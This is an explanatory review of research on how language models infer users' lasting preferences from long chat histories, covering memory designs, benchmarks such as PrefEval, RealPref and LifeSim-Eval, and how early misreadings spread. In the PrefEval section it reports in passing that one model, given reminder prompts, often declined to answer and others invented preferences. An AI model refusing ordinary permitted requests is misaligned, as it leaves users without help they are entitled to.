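# How well language models infer a user's lasting preferences from long conversations, and how early misreadings spread

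## The task of working out what a user prefers from past conversations

Preference inference is the task of working out what a person wants from what they have said and done, including wants they never stated. AI assistants such as ChatGPT face this task because people now talk with the same assistant for months and expect its answers to fit things they mentioned in passing months earlier. The language model, the program that writes the assistant's replies, does not retain anything between conversations on its own, so developers add a memory, which is any store that carries information about a user from one conversation to the next. The memory often contains a user profile, a written or structured description of the person's traits and preferences that the model uses when answering.

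Ana, a hypothetical user, enjoys exercising with others but gives up when she exercises alone. She never tells the assistant this. In March she asks for a gym routine and says she is willing to try one. In April she reports that she can't stick to it. In June, while asking about knee pain, she mentions that a group dance class felt great. Dozens of conversations about tax forms and cover letters separate these remarks. In September she asks how to get fit before winter. A model will suggest a class or a running club if it connects the three remarks, and probably another gym routine if it misses them.

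The remarks do not show that Ana is an extrovert or that she wants company on holiday. Listing either in her profile would be over-inference, which means asserting something about a user that the available evidence does not support, whether or not it is true.

### Kinds of preference, and ways of showing them

A stable preference holds across situations and over months, while a situational preference holds only under particular conditions, such as at work or when ill. *Beyond Static Profiles* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset built around this difference. In one example, a person likes light flavours at home and strong ones in restaurants. A profile that records only one of these preferences is wrong in the other setting, so the correct entry must include the condition under which each applies.

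Psychologists have long split behaviour in a similar way. *Personas Are Not People* (2026) writes this split as Y = τ + s(X) + ε, where Y is what the person does, τ is their stable level, s(X) is their response to the situation X, and ε is noise. A single remark gives only one value of Y, which isn't enough to recover τ. The stable part may also be the smaller one. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) estimates that stable differences between people account for about 27% of the variation in the psychological traits they express, and that context and measurement error account for the rest. A taste in exercise may well be more stable than a mood in an online post, but the estimate is still a reason to distrust any profile entry based on one occasion.

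Stable preferences can still change. In *HorizonBench*, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) found that 17.5% of the planned events they followed in people's lives shifted several related preferences at once. A belief-update failure occurs when a model keeps answering based on the old preference after the evidence shows a change.

Users also differ in whether they state a preference outright (explicit expression) or reveal it only through choices, reactions or passing remarks (implicit expression). *Towards Natural Personalization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses four grades, from most to least explicit. In the first, the user states the preference directly. In the second, the user mentions it plainly while talking about something else. In the third, the user hints at it, for instance by wondering how people "drag themselves onto a treadmill every single day". In the fourth, the preference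 can be inferred only by combining experiences the user reports over several conversations. Ana's story follows the paper's example of this fourth grade.

Interpreting such hints seems to be harder than finding them. *PersonaMem-v2* (2025), a test with simulated users, found that models with strong reasoning did best, and concluded that interpreting subtle signals was the main bottleneck. It also found that models rely on stereotypes when they have little evidence. Average accuracy was 48.9% when a user's preference matched a common stereotype and 33.0% when it went against one. A model would presumably be less likely to suggest the dance class if a retired engineer had made Ana's remarks.

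### Three forms of memory

The simplest way to use past conversations is to give the model all of them. The amount of text a model can take in at once is called its context window, and current windows hold months of chat. The second way is retrieval, which means searching past conversations for passages similar to the current question and showing the model only those. The third is to summarize the conversations. The summary is called a running summary if the model rewrites it after each conversation and then reads it in place of the original text.

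*Do Personalized LLMs Need the Whole Conversation?* (Hayashi and Shin, 2026) compared the full history, retrieval and a one-off summary on the same 180 questions, drawn from the PersonaMem-v2 users. Each history ran to about 157,000 characters. The model had to pick which of four replies best suited the user, so guessing would score 25%.

| What the model read | Share of the history | GPT-5.6-terra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
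|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 20.0% | 21.7% |
| Full history | 100% | 43.3% | 54.4% |
| Retrieved sentences | 4.7% | 40.6% | 54.4% |
| Summary | 5.5% | 43.3% | 50.0% |
| Only the passage that reveals the preference | 1.1% | 58.9% | 70.0% |

Both models scored 15.6 points lower with the full history than with only the one relevant passage, so irrelevant text hurts performance even when no information is missing. GPT-5.6-terra still missed four in ten questions when given the right passage, which fits the view that interpretation is a separate difficulty.

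Retrieval fails when the question shares few words with the remark that reveals the preference. Ana's September question is about getting fit, but her June remark is in a conversation about a knee. Hayashi and Shin's search found at least one relevant sentence for only 61% of the questions. Events that change a preference without naming it are even harder to find. Li and colleagues found that keyword search retrieved the conversation containing such an event less often than random selection did.

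A summary has a different weakness. The model writes it before seeing the question, so it can leave out a detail that the question depends on. One simulated user had remarked in passing that she preferred modern skincare to heritage remedies. Retrieval kept the remark, but the summary focused on art, her main interest, and left it out. Both models then answered a skincare question wrongly when using the summary. Across the 30 questions about preferences that defy a stereotype, summaries scored 36.7% and 33.3% with the two models, while retrieval scored 50.0% with both. Summaries did better than retrieval on preferences that fit a stereotype. Thirty questions is a small sample, but the pattern is plausible because condensing a description of someone makes it more stereotypical. Both shortcuts also did badly when the user had asked the assistant to forget something. Hayashi and Shin suspect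 that the shortened material kept the preference but omitted the request to forget it.

A running summary can also lose details as it is repeatedly copied. In a case from *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026), a line recording a user's loyalty to a skincare brand was 40% of the way through the summary after session 8 and 93% of the way through after session 30. The program enforced a word limit by cutting text from the end, and by session 35 the summary no longer mentioned the brand.

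A recorded preference can also change when a model rewrites its notes. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) illustrates how a mild preference can grow stronger with each rewrite. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) records a real case of a related error, in which a woman's plan to found an academy became the statement that she was "actively building" it. Ana's "the class felt great" could similarly become "loves dance" and then "dances regularly". *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) tested a remedy on problem-solving agents rather than user profiles. Scores rose by 26.8 points when the model could only add notes and could not see its earlier notes while writing new ones.

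### Simulated users and machine judges

Researchers cannot score any of these methods without knowing what the user really prefers, and a log of real conversations does not contain that. *UPSHIFT* (2026) treats satisfaction as a judgment of the user's that no outside program can observe. The log holds indirect evidence, such as a follow-up message asking for a different kind of answer. Li and colleagues add that one history can fit several sequences of preferences, so the history alone cannot show which is correct.

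Most researchers therefore write down a set of preferences first, then have a language model generate conversations for a simulated user who holds them. They can then test profile recovery by comparing the profile a model infers with the one they wrote.

Simulated users don't behave quite like real ones. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave 451 people and 31 simulators the same 165 customer-service tasks with the same assistant. People sent short messages in 29.0% of their turns, compared with 1.0% for GPT-4o playing the customer. Simulators also volunteered details that people left out, and rarely acted angry. The assistant succeeded on 63.6% of tasks with people and on as many as 77.8% with simulators, a difference the paper describes as an "easy mode". *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026), which covers 16 other kinds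 of use, also found that simulated users fail to reproduce some of real users' behavior.

Returning a parcel is very different from six months of chat, so the size of that gap may not carry over, but its direction probably does. A simulated Ana is likely to drop more and clearer hints than a real one. In the dialogues of Gao and colleagues, nearly half of all turns bear strongly on the preference under test, a far higher share than three remarks among dozens of conversations about tax. Generated questions can also reveal their own answers. In an early version of their experiment, Hayashi and Shin found that models answered about half of the generated questions correctly without reading any conversation. Guo and colleagues describe their dataset as a controlled diagnostic and not a complete simulation of real users, which seems the right way to treat all of these datasets.

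Multiple-choice answers can be scored against a key, but for free text most researchers use an LLM judge, a language model that scores or labels the output of other models. Gao and colleagues show their judge the user's true profile, while the models under test see only the dialogues. The judge only has to compare each answer with the profile, which should be easier than inferring preferences from the dialogues. When they had a second judge score 1,000 of the answers, the two judges' scores were within one point of each other, on a five-point scale, about 90% of the time.

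However, two models can agree with each other and still disagree with people. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) compared model judges with human raters on 300 responses and found that a judge can give very stable scores but have limited agreement with the humans. Zhou and colleagues found that one judge, GPT-5.1, overrated overall quality by 18% of the scale.

### Errors that average out and errors that do not

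Suppose that each remark Ana makes about exercise has a 0.7 probability of matching her preference for company, and that the remarks err independently. The others suggest the opposite, perhaps because she wanted a quiet run after a bad day. A reader starts from even odds and sees four remarks that favour company and one that favours solitude. By Bayes' rule, which revises a probability on new evidence, each remark favouring company multiplies the odds that she prefers it by 0.7/0.3, or 7/3, and each remark favouring solitude divides them by 7/3. The remark favouring solitude cancels one of the four others, so the odds are (7/3)³, or about 12.7 to 1, which is a probability of about 93%.

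When all remarks are equally reliable, the reader can follow the majority instead of calculating odds. If each remark points the right way 70% of the time, the majority is right about 78% of the time with three remarks, 90% with nine and 98% with twenty-five. A reader who commits to whatever the first remark suggests is right 70% of the time, however long the conversation runs.

How strongly the nine remarks suggest a lasting preference depends heavily on whether they are independent. If they all date from one month when Ana was ill, they share a cause and may count for little more than one remark. Treating them as nine separate pieces of evidence can make a situational preference look stable.

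A reader is more likely to go wrong by interpreting later remarks in light of the first than by ignoring them. Rabin and Schrag (1999), in *First Impressions Matter*, modelled this in people who sometimes mistake evidence against a current belief for evidence in its favour, without noticing. Suppose a reader wrongly believes Ana likes to train alone, and three of every ten new remarks support that belief by chance. If the reader also misreads a share q of the other seven, then 3 + 7q of the ten seem to support the mistake, which is a majority once q exceeds 2/7, or about 29%. Above that threshold, further conversation tends to strengthen the error, while below it, the reader will correct the error given enough evidence. Rabin and Schrag prove that a reader above the threshold can become nearly certain of something false even after an infinite amount of evidence.

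*Updating Beliefs when Evidence is Open to Interpretation* (Fryer, Harms and Jackson, 2017) gets a similar result from storage alone. In the sequence a, b, ab, ab, a, ab, b, b, a is a remark that favours company, b is one that favours solitude, and ab could mean either. The sequence contains two clear remarks for company and three for solitude. A reader who already leans towards company, and who stores each ambiguous remark under the meaning that seems likelier, records a, b, a, a, a, a, b, b. The record now has five remarks for company and three for solitude, with no sign that three of the five are guesses. The paper shows that this way of storing remarks is close to optimal for someone who cares mostly about the next few decisions, but it is a poor choice for an assistant meant to serve the same person for years.

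Independent noise averages out as remarks accumulate, but an error does not if it enters the profile and guides the reading of later remarks. Language models are prone to such errors, at least within a single conversation. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) gave models their instructions piece by piece and found that those that attempted an answer early did worse, apparently because their first assumptions clashed with what the user said later. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026) reviews further evidence of this weakness, as well as evidence that models can often correct an error once someone tells them where it is.

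Memory lets a mistake outlast the conversation that produced it. Error propagation is the influence of one mistake on later memory, answers and user questions. If the assistant keeps giving Ana gym routines, she will ask about them, and her questions will look like new evidence that she likes them. Whether anyone can still undo the mistake depends largely on what the memory has kept. *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026) found that when a summary keeps a wrong conclusion but drops its source, a model that is later corrected lacks the information to work out the right one, and a more capable model does no better.

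## Preferences hidden in long transcripts, from PrefEval to RealPref

Tests on full transcripts show how often models overlook or misread a preference even when no information has been lost in storage. A memory system can add to these errors.

In *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?*, Zhao, Hong and colleagues (2025) presented an early test of this kind, PrefEval. They wrote 1,000 pairs, each with a preference and a later question, and expressed each preference in three ways, for 3,000 pairs in total. They chose questions to which a generic answer would probably go against the preference. For example, a user who dislikes jazz might ask what to do in New Orleans. They inserted up to about 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of unrelated exchanges from real chat logs between the preference and the question.

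After only ten unrelated exchanges, most of the ten models followed the preference less than 10% of the time, even when the user had stated it outright. Zhao and colleagues also tried adding a reminder, a single sentence telling the model to consider the user's earlier preferences. For questions about restaurants, three of the stronger models of 2024 followed the preference this often:

| Model | 10 exchanges | 10, with reminder | 300 exchanges | 300, with reminder |
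|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7% | 45% | 2% | 2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7% | 91% | 9% | 5% |
| o1-preview | 50% | 98% | 14% | 98% |

A one-sentence reminder raised the score of OpenAI's o1-preview from 14% to 98% at 300 exchanges, so the model could evidently find the preference but mostly didn't without the reminder. The other two models had the same problem at ten exchanges, but at 300 the reminder didn't help them. With reminders and similar prompts, some models also began to invent preferences, and Claude 3 Sonnet often declined to answer because it couldn't recall any.

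Each PrefEval history tests a single preference, and the surrounding chat comes from strangers. PersonaMem (2025) instead gave each of 20 simulated people their own long history of up to 60 conversations, though they mostly stated their preferences openly. Its successor, PersonaMem-v2, has 1,000 simulated people who reveal preferences incidentally while asking for help with everyday tasks, such as an email that mentions what they eat. Models handled the user's own preferences correctly 42.1% of the time, but only 17.5% of the time when they had to recognize that a preference belonged to someone else. For example, an assistant that helps Ana write to a sister who runs marathons could easily conclude that Ana runs marathons.

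CUPID, another test from 2025, used 756 histories in which which preference applies depends on the context of the request. No model reached 50% precision (the share of its inferences that were correct) or 65% recall (the share of the relevant preferences that it found).

### How RealPref builds its users

RealPref, which Guo and colleagues released in March 2026, simulates coherent users and controls how openly they speak and how much text surrounds the evidence of their preferences. The researchers began with 150 one-sentence descriptions of people and kept 100 after two rounds of manual checks. GPT-4.1 expanded each description into a profile, then wrote a list of life events and 12 preferences, and the researchers kept 10 of the preferences. Each preference stems from an event. For example, one user turned against sugary drinks after they left her sluggish at a beauty workshop.

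GPT-4.1 had instructions to avoid preferences that a model could guess, such as disliking fast food in general, and to include some unhealthy or unusual ones. The instructions also distinguished four logical types of preference: preferring one thing to another, disliking something, accepting only one thing, and liking something without minding the alternatives. The type matters for scoring, because suggesting a steakhouse is a worse mistake for someone who eats only vegetarian food than for someone who merely enjoys it.

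For each preference, GPT-4.1 then wrote four versions of the conversations, ranging from stating the preference outright to revealing it through experiences spread over several conversations. It also wrote 10 to 15 conversations about the user's life events. All this personal material comes to only about 2,000 tokens. The rest of each history is filler, made up of factual questions, troubleshooting and small talk that reveal nothing about the user.

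Guo and colleagues spread filler among the personal conversations to make histories of 37,000, 72,000 and 142,000 tokens. In the longest of these, the personal material makes up about 1.4% of the text. A second 142,000-token version puts most of the filler after the last personal conversation, so the evidence is further from the question but the length is the same. Another version has 247,000 tokens.

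### A test item about exercise

One RealPref user, a makeup artist, finds gym routines monotonous and prefers spontaneous activity such as dancing at community events. In the most implicit version, she first asks for help sticking to a fitness routine. She has heard people praise gym workouts but admits she zones out on the treadmill. In a later conversation, she says she joined a flash mob dance group on a whim and enjoyed it far more than any gym session. After the filler, she asks how to stay active in her free time.

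The model answers this question in one of three formats. In the free-answer format, it writes its own response. In the multiple-choice format, it picks from community dance events, group classes at a gym, a structured home programme, or a weightlifting schedule. In the true-or-false format, it sees just one of these options and judges whether that option would suit her.

Three of the four options are fixed routines, so the dance events stand out even to a model that knows nothing about the user. Guo and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite the multiple-choice questions without any history, and it got 56.3% right, compared with 25% expected from guessing. On the true-or-false questions it got 54.6%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Multiple-choice scores on RealPref are therefore a weak measure of preference inference. PersonaMem-v2 should have less of this problem, because its makers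 discarded questions that a model could answer without the history.

Claude Sonnet 4 judges the free-form answers and gives each one three scores from 1 to 5. The alignment score measures whether the suggestions fit the user's preference. An answer to the makeup artist that offers only gym routines gets 1, one that mixes them with other activities gets 2, and one that avoids them gets at least 4. The second score measures general usefulness, and the third, awareness, depends on whether the answer mentions the preference. An assistant that suggested salsa nights without explaining why would lose marks for awareness, although plenty of users would be happy with that answer. On 100 answers, the judge's scores correlated at 0.88 with human judges' scores.

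The hints are easy to understand. When people saw only the relevant conversations, they answered 98% of the questions correctly for the third grade of expression and 96% for the fourth. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did about as well, scoring 96.9% and 95.2% on the true-or-false questions. Errors in the full test must therefore come largely from failing to find or use the hint. PersonaMem-v2 pointed to interpretation as the main difficulty, but its hints are probably subtler than the ones here, such as a user saying that a dance beat every gym session, which is close to stating a preference.

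### The cost of subtler hints and longer histories

Guo and colleagues tested seven models and found that scores generally fell as users expressed their preferences more implicitly and as histories grew longer. The size of the drop varied widely between models. The table lists the declines that were statistically significant on all three scores, for the models they included in these comparisons.

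| Model | Declines with more implicit expression | Declines with longer histories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini | From outright statement to plain mention, and from either of these to both implicit grades | At every step up to 142,000 tokens, and again when filler follows the evidence |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | From outright statement to each other grade | At every step up to 142,000 tokens |
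| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | From outright statement to each other grade | None |
| Qwen3-235B | None | From 2,000 to 37,000 tokens only |
| Llama 3.3 70B | None | – |

Guo and colleagues suggest that the weaker models in the lower rows seldom use the user's preferences when they write an answer, so their scores change little when a preference is harder to find. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini scored much higher to begin with, so their scores had further to fall.

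No model did significantly worse on the fourth grade than on the third, even though the fourth requires combining several conversations. The difficulty seems to increase mainly when preferences go from stated to unstated. Spreading a story over several conversations may help, since a model that misses one part can still pick up another.

In repeated runs on part of the dataset, with the fourth grade of expression and 37,000 tokens of history, GPT-5 mini answered 81.5% of true-or-false questions correctly and DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 67.9%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, generally a weaker model than either, had scored 95.2% when it saw only the relevant conversations. The comparison is rough because the models differ, but it agrees with Hayashi and Shin's finding that irrelevant text alone hurts performance.

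GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini also scored lower when most of the filler came after the personal conversations, even though the total length was the same. If Ana reveals a preference in March and never mentions it again, a model is therefore more likely to miss it in September than the length of her history alone would suggest.

*PersonaMem-v2* found no significant difference between histories of 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, which seems to conflict with RealPref's results. The filler may explain this. PersonaMem-v2 adds debugging sessions and mathematics problems, which a model can easily ignore when the question is about hobbies, while RealPref's small talk is harder to tell apart from the evidence. Real histories are probably closer to RealPref in this respect, since most of their irrelevant text also comes from the user and concerns their life.

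A reminder helped here too. It added about 35 tokens to a prompt of roughly 147,000, and at that length it helped the GPT-5 models about as much as worked examples did. Retrieval helped more when the history strained a model's capacity. With retrieval, RealPref still gives the model the full history, followed by the five exchanges most similar to the question.

A small additional experiment compared retrieval with Mem0, a program that uses a model to extract short facts from conversations and store them. Qwen3-235B wrote the answers, with 142,000 tokens of history. When users had stated their preferences outright, its awareness score was about the same with retrieval (4.45 out of 5) as with Mem0 (4.48). For the fourth grade, it scored 3.70 with retrieval and 4.29 with Mem0. Mem0 probably did better there because it can store the conclusion in advance. It would also preserve a wrong conclusion,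 but the experiment did not test this.

### Preferences that the user never revealed

RealPref also gives each user three generalized preferences, which never appear in the conversations but are supposed to follow from several preferences that do. One user likes street food and dislikes fine dining, stays in artist-run guesthouses, and experiments with fantasy makeup. According to the dataset, she also prefers independent films to formulaic blockbusters.

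Models scored lower on these questions than on the original preferences. A reminder raised the scores. With it, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama 3.3 70B scored higher than they had on the original preferences without a reminder, while the GPT-5 models improved but still scored lower than they had. Guo and colleagues conclude that models lack the initiative to apply a preference to a new situation.

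It is less clear that models should always generalize this way. Under the dataset's own rules, a generalization must rest on the same reason as the original preference and stay within a neighbouring area of life. A user who wants bullet points in work emails may want them in meeting notes, but the assistant should not become blunt in casual chat. Inferring taste in films from taste in food and guesthouses goes much further, and many people with unusual taste in hotels enjoy blockbusters. A model that doesn't assume the user dislikes them loses marks, even though it may be avoiding over-inference. Guo and colleagues checked by hand that each generalized preference was reasonable, but a plausible guess can still be wrong about a particular person. Low scores on these preferences are therefore weaker evidence of a fault than low scores on preferences the user revealed.

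### Asking questions and training

An assistant can also ask users about their preferences. In *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?*, Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues (2025) gave simulated users up to three hidden preferences, which the users revealed only in reply to questions. The assistant could ask up to ten questions, and after each reply it wrote a complete answer to the user's request. It succeeded as soon as one of these answers satisfied every preference.

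The four models tested were small or inexpensive, and they often did well. Tsaknakis and colleagues report success rates of 32% to 98%, although some results for individual topics were lower. With three hidden preferences, all four models succeeded about 90% of the time on medical questions but only 20% to 50% of the time on shopping.

The order of the questions affected how many a model needed. One user wanted restaurants in Mumbai and avoided spicy food. GPT-4o-mini asked about cuisine, then the style of restaurant, then dietary restrictions, and identified the preference after three questions. Qwen2.5-7B pursued the user's interest in Indian food by asking about regions, local dishes and festivals, and needed five questions.

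Models succeeded even more often when users commented on drafts without waiting for a question. GPT-4o-mini's success rate on patent summaries rose from 64% to 100%. Both figures overstate how well a real assistant would do, because an outside judge ended each conversation at the first answer that worked, whereas a real assistant wouldn't know which of its ten drafts to send. Still, the results show that even modest models can uncover a preference when they ask about it. Their most common mistakes were neglecting a preference they had already found or applying it only in part.

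Training also helps. *PersonaMem-v2* used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards answers that earn a reward, to train Qwen3-4B, a very small model, on 18,000 questions about simulated users. The trained model scored 53.8% on multiple-choice questions and 56.0% on free answers, compared with 45.6% and 46.2% for GPT-5-Chat. In Hayashi and Shin's test, which used other questions about PersonaMem-v2 users, the much newer Claude Opus 5.5 only reached about the trained model's level.

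A second version of Qwen3-4B learned to keep a running summary. It read the history in pieces of up to 5,000 tokens, rewrote a memory of at most 2,048 tokens after each piece, and answered from the memory alone. It scored 55.2% and 60.7%, slightly better than the version that read everything. At least some of the information that running summaries usually lose can therefore be kept if training rewards the model for keeping details that later questions need.

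The same process generated the training and test questions, so although the test users were new to the model, some of the improvement may come from learning the style of hint used in this dataset. Zhao and colleagues give some reason to expect wider benefits. They trained a small Mistral model on 80% of PrefEval's topics and saw large gains on the other 20%. Training on conversations with ten unrelated exchanges also improved its performance on conversations with seventy.

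### Knowing a preference and acting on it

Most of these tests score only the final answer, so they can't distinguish a model that missed the preference from one that had it but ignored it. *Know It, Act on It* (Feng, Ma and Chersoni, July 2026) separates the two by testing each preference twice. The first test is a direct question about the preference, such as whether the user has any seasonal allergies. The second is a task that the preference should affect, such as choosing a place for a spring picnic. A system passes the second test only if its answer takes more account of the preference than the same model's answer without any memory.

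The study tested 16 systems on 1,000 preferences from 50 PersonaMem-v2 users. Four were models that read the full history, and the other twelve combined GPT-4o-mini with retrieval or memory. Each preference appeared in three versions. In the first, the user states it outright, for example by saying that pollen gives them hay fever. In the second, it is a side detail in a task, such as polishing an email that mentions sneezing and suggests a tea house instead of the park. In the third, the user never names the allergy but talks about closely related things, including watery eyes near blossom and tablets that won't cause drowsiness.

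| System | Recalled: stated outright | Recalled: side detail | Recalled: implied | Acted on, as a share of those recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, full history | 83.7% | 9.1% | 11.3% | 16.3% |
| GPT-4o, full history | 99.0% | 37.2% | 60.7% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash, full history | 99.5% | 56.1% | 80.9% | 57.0% |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet, full history | 99.3% | 49.0% | 80.4% | about two-thirds |
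| GPT-4o-mini with Mem0 | 97.7% | 30.9% | 52.3% | 54.6% |

GPT-4o could state almost every preference that users had expressed outright, but it acted on only 37.9% of those it recalled. Even Claude 4.6 Sonnet, the best of the 16 models, failed to act on about a third of the preferences it recalled. Feng and colleagues attribute the two leading models' results partly to their million-token context windows. But the histories average only about 30,000 tokens, which fits easily into the window of every model in the table, so general ability is a more likely reason.

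Side details were harder to recall than preferences the user never named. This complicates a single scale from explicit to implicit, because how prominent a subject is in the conversation can matter more than how directly the user speaks. Someone who spends a whole conversation on sneezing and blossom gives a model more to notice than someone whose email mentions a tea house. Ana's remark about the dance class, which she made while asking about her knee, is one of these harder side details.

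Mem0 improved GPT-4o-mini's use of preferences more than its recall of them. Average recall rose from about 35% to 60%, while the share of recalled preferences that the model acted on more than tripled. Feng and colleagues think that a short list of facts is easier to act on than a long transcript. Some other memory programs did much worse. With Zep, which stores facts in a network of linked entries, GPT-4o-mini recalled only 52.9% of preferences that users had stated outright, well below its score with the plain transcript.

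The memory systems used health and medical preferences at the lowest rate, followed by those related to therapy and emotions. Poor recall doesn't explain the low rate for therapy-related preferences, since the systems remembered these better than any other kind. Connecting a pollen allergy to a picnic takes a step of reasoning that recommending a favourite cuisine doesn't, and an assistant that misses the connection could harm the user.

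Feng and colleagues diagnosed all 722 cases in which the Mem0 system recalled a preference but failed to act on it. They first replaced the retrieved memory with the original conversation containing the preference. If the system then passed, they attributed the failure to retrieval. If it still failed, they gave it the preference as a plain sentence. They attributed the failure to comprehension if the system passed this time, and to an inability to apply the preference if it failed again.

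| Cause of the failure | Stated outright (273 cases) | Side detail (168 cases) | Implied (281 cases) | All 722 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 48.7% | 11.3% | 24.9% | 30.7% |
| Comprehension | 34.8% | 69.6% | 60.9% | 53.0% |
| Application | 16.5% | 19.0% | 14.2% | 16.2% |

Retrieval errors caused nearly half the failures for preferences that users had stated outright. A system that retrieves a user's remark about hay fever when asked directly about allergies often misses it when asked for picnic ideas.

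In every case counted as a comprehension failure, the system had already given the right answer when asked directly, so it held the information in some usable form. Mem0 had probably stored the preference as a short fact, while the check made GPT-4o-mini extract it again from a raw conversation in the middle of another task. The 53% for comprehension therefore measures how often the model overlooks a preference in ordinary text when nobody asks about it, and a stronger model would probably do better. The application failures are easier to interpret, because GPT-4o-mini ignored the preference in about one case in six even when the prompt contained a sentence such as "This user has a pollen allergy".

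## Recovering a profile across ten life events in LifeSim-Eval

PrefEval and RealPref test whether a model can find and use one preference at a time. An assistant that keeps a profile also has to revise its description of the whole person after each conversation, and the description should become more accurate with each one. Duan, Huang and Wei (2026) tested whether it does in *LifeSim*. They built a test, LifeSim-Eval, using a program that simulates people who go through a series of events and ask an assistant for help with each event.

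### How LifeSim simulates a life

Each user's profile combines demographic attributes such as age and income, the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), and long-term preferences. The preferences cover 40 dimensions drawn from psychological theories of human needs, such as the need for autonomy or for emotional support. They are much broader than the preferences in PrefEval, such as a dislike of jazz. Duan and colleagues assembled a pool of one million such profiles from Twitter accounts.

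To generate events, the program follows a real person's recorded movements, taken from a year of check-ins in New York and Tokyo, and adds the weather. At each place it decides at random whether an event happens, with a probability that rises with the time since the last one. If one does, a language model proposes one physical, one psychological and one environmental event that would suit the user and the place. For each proposal, the program retrieves three similar events from a collection of about 113,500, each paired with a request derived from real chat logs. A model then ranks the nine candidates by plausibility and discards impossible ones. The program picks one with a probability proportional to e^(−rank), so if all nine remain, it picks the first about 63% of the time and the second about 23%. In one event, a user slips on a wet path at the zoo, twists an ankle and asks for a recovery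 plan.

The LifeSim-Eval data can contain mistakes. One printed example shows the profile of a young woman above a list of events that happen to a middle-aged married man. A check-in labelled "Subway", probably a station, was interpreted as someone eating a late sandwich. Duan and colleagues checked the long histories by hand for consistency, so such mistakes may be rare, but no model could recover a profile that the conversations contradict.

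Another model, Qwen3-32B, plays the user. Its instructions are to write short messages, avoid revealing personal information and let its preferences show in how it speaks. It should also respond with mild disapproval if the assistant goes against a preference. Much of the evidence about these preferences therefore comes from reactions to the assistant's suggestions, so an assistant that keeps making the same suggestion will learn little.

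LifeSim-Eval has 120 users with 10 events each, or 1,200 scenarios across eight areas of daily life.

### Scores after a single conversation

In the first setting, the assistant talks with the user about one event for up to 20 turns, with no earlier history. It also marks each of the user's preference dimensions as low or high. The profile recovery score is the share of these marks that match the true profile, averaged over all scenarios.

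Random guessing would score 50% on average. Always giving the same answer could score higher. For example, if 60% of the true values were "high", a model that always answered "high" would score 60% without reading anything. Duan and colleagues don't report how often each value occurs, so the baseline may be above 50%.

The 14 models scored between 57.1% and 65.0%. A model that knows a share k of the values and guesses the rest at random scores k + (1 − k)/2. By this formula, GPT-5's score of 60.3% corresponds to knowing about 21% of the profile, and DeepSeek-V3.2's 65.0% to knowing 30%. DeepSeek-V3.2 also generated the events, which may have given it an advantage.

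The table shows these scores and three other measures for 11 of the models. Implicit intentions are needs that the user doesn't state but that a good answer should meet.

| Model | Profile recovery | Implicit intentions recognized | Rigid replies | Replies ending in a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 60.3% | 52.2% | 11.2% | 16.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60.9% | 49.2% | 13.5% | 51.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 65.0% | 54.6% | 30.8% | 20.9% |
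| gpt-oss-120B | 59.8% | 44.3% | 16.3% | 1.7% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 57.1% | 43.7% | 23.4% | 2.0% |
| Gemma3-27B | 61.8% | 44.2% | 40.1% | 34.2% |
| Gemma3-12B | 60.7% | 35.8% | 62.7% | 13.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 61.7% | 51.2% | 42.1% | 9.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 61.8% | 46.3% | 52.6% | 4.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.5% | 44.4% | 61.8% | 5.1% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 58.5% | 40.3% | 64.2% | 12.6% |

Profile recovery hardly depends on how capable the model is. GPT-5 recognized more implicit intentions than Qwen3-8B, a far smaller model, but scored about the same on profile recovery. One conversation probably doesn't contain enough evidence. Someone who asks about a sore ankle reveals little about how they handle conflict, and a careful human reader might not do much better than the models.

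The last two columns measure habits that Duan and colleagues noticed when reading the conversations. In one conversation, a man asks how to burn fat. He wants something gentle that doesn't involve running, such as swimming, but doesn't say so at first. The assistant recommends strength training and high-intensity intervals, then gives more detail on each as he asks follow-up questions. Finally he says he doesn't want to run or do high-impact workouts, and asks for an option that fits. The assistant tells him to adjust the intensity and choose exercises he feels comfortable with.

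The assistant never asked what kind of exercise the user liked, and its advice barely changed when he told it. Duan and colleagues call the second failure rigid reasoning. GPT-4o labelled 11.2% to 64.2% of replies as rigid, depending on the model, and larger models generally gave fewer rigid replies. The researchers also measured how readily models ask questions by the share of replies that ended in one, which ranged from 1.7% to 51.2%.

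Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked by far the most questions, but its profile recovery was only average. The count includes any closing question, even an offer of more tips, so a high count is weak evidence that the model asked anything useful. Tsaknakis and colleagues did find that even modest models could uncover hidden preferences by asking, but the preferences in their test were directly relevant to the request.

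The scores for implicit intentions come from three LLM judges, all of which are also among the models tested. On 150 conversations, the judges' average scores agreed well with those of three human annotators (0.80 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). LLM judges may be less reliable for rating the simulated user. When Duan and colleagues removed the user's memory of what the assistant had already told it, an LLM judge's rating for consistency with the profile fell from 96.0 to 86.0, while human ratings fell only from 95.3 to 94.4.

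### A running summary that doesn't always improve

The second setting uses 100 users with histories of one to ten events. Each conversation has only three turns, and the longest histories total just over 14,000 tokens. The user reveals their preferences in the first conversation, and the test comes in the last. As histories grew, models met explicit requests equally well but met fewer implicit intentions. Each extra event adds text and moves the test further from the first conversation, so either could have caused the decline. RealPref separated the two and found that both lowered the scores of the GPT-5 models.

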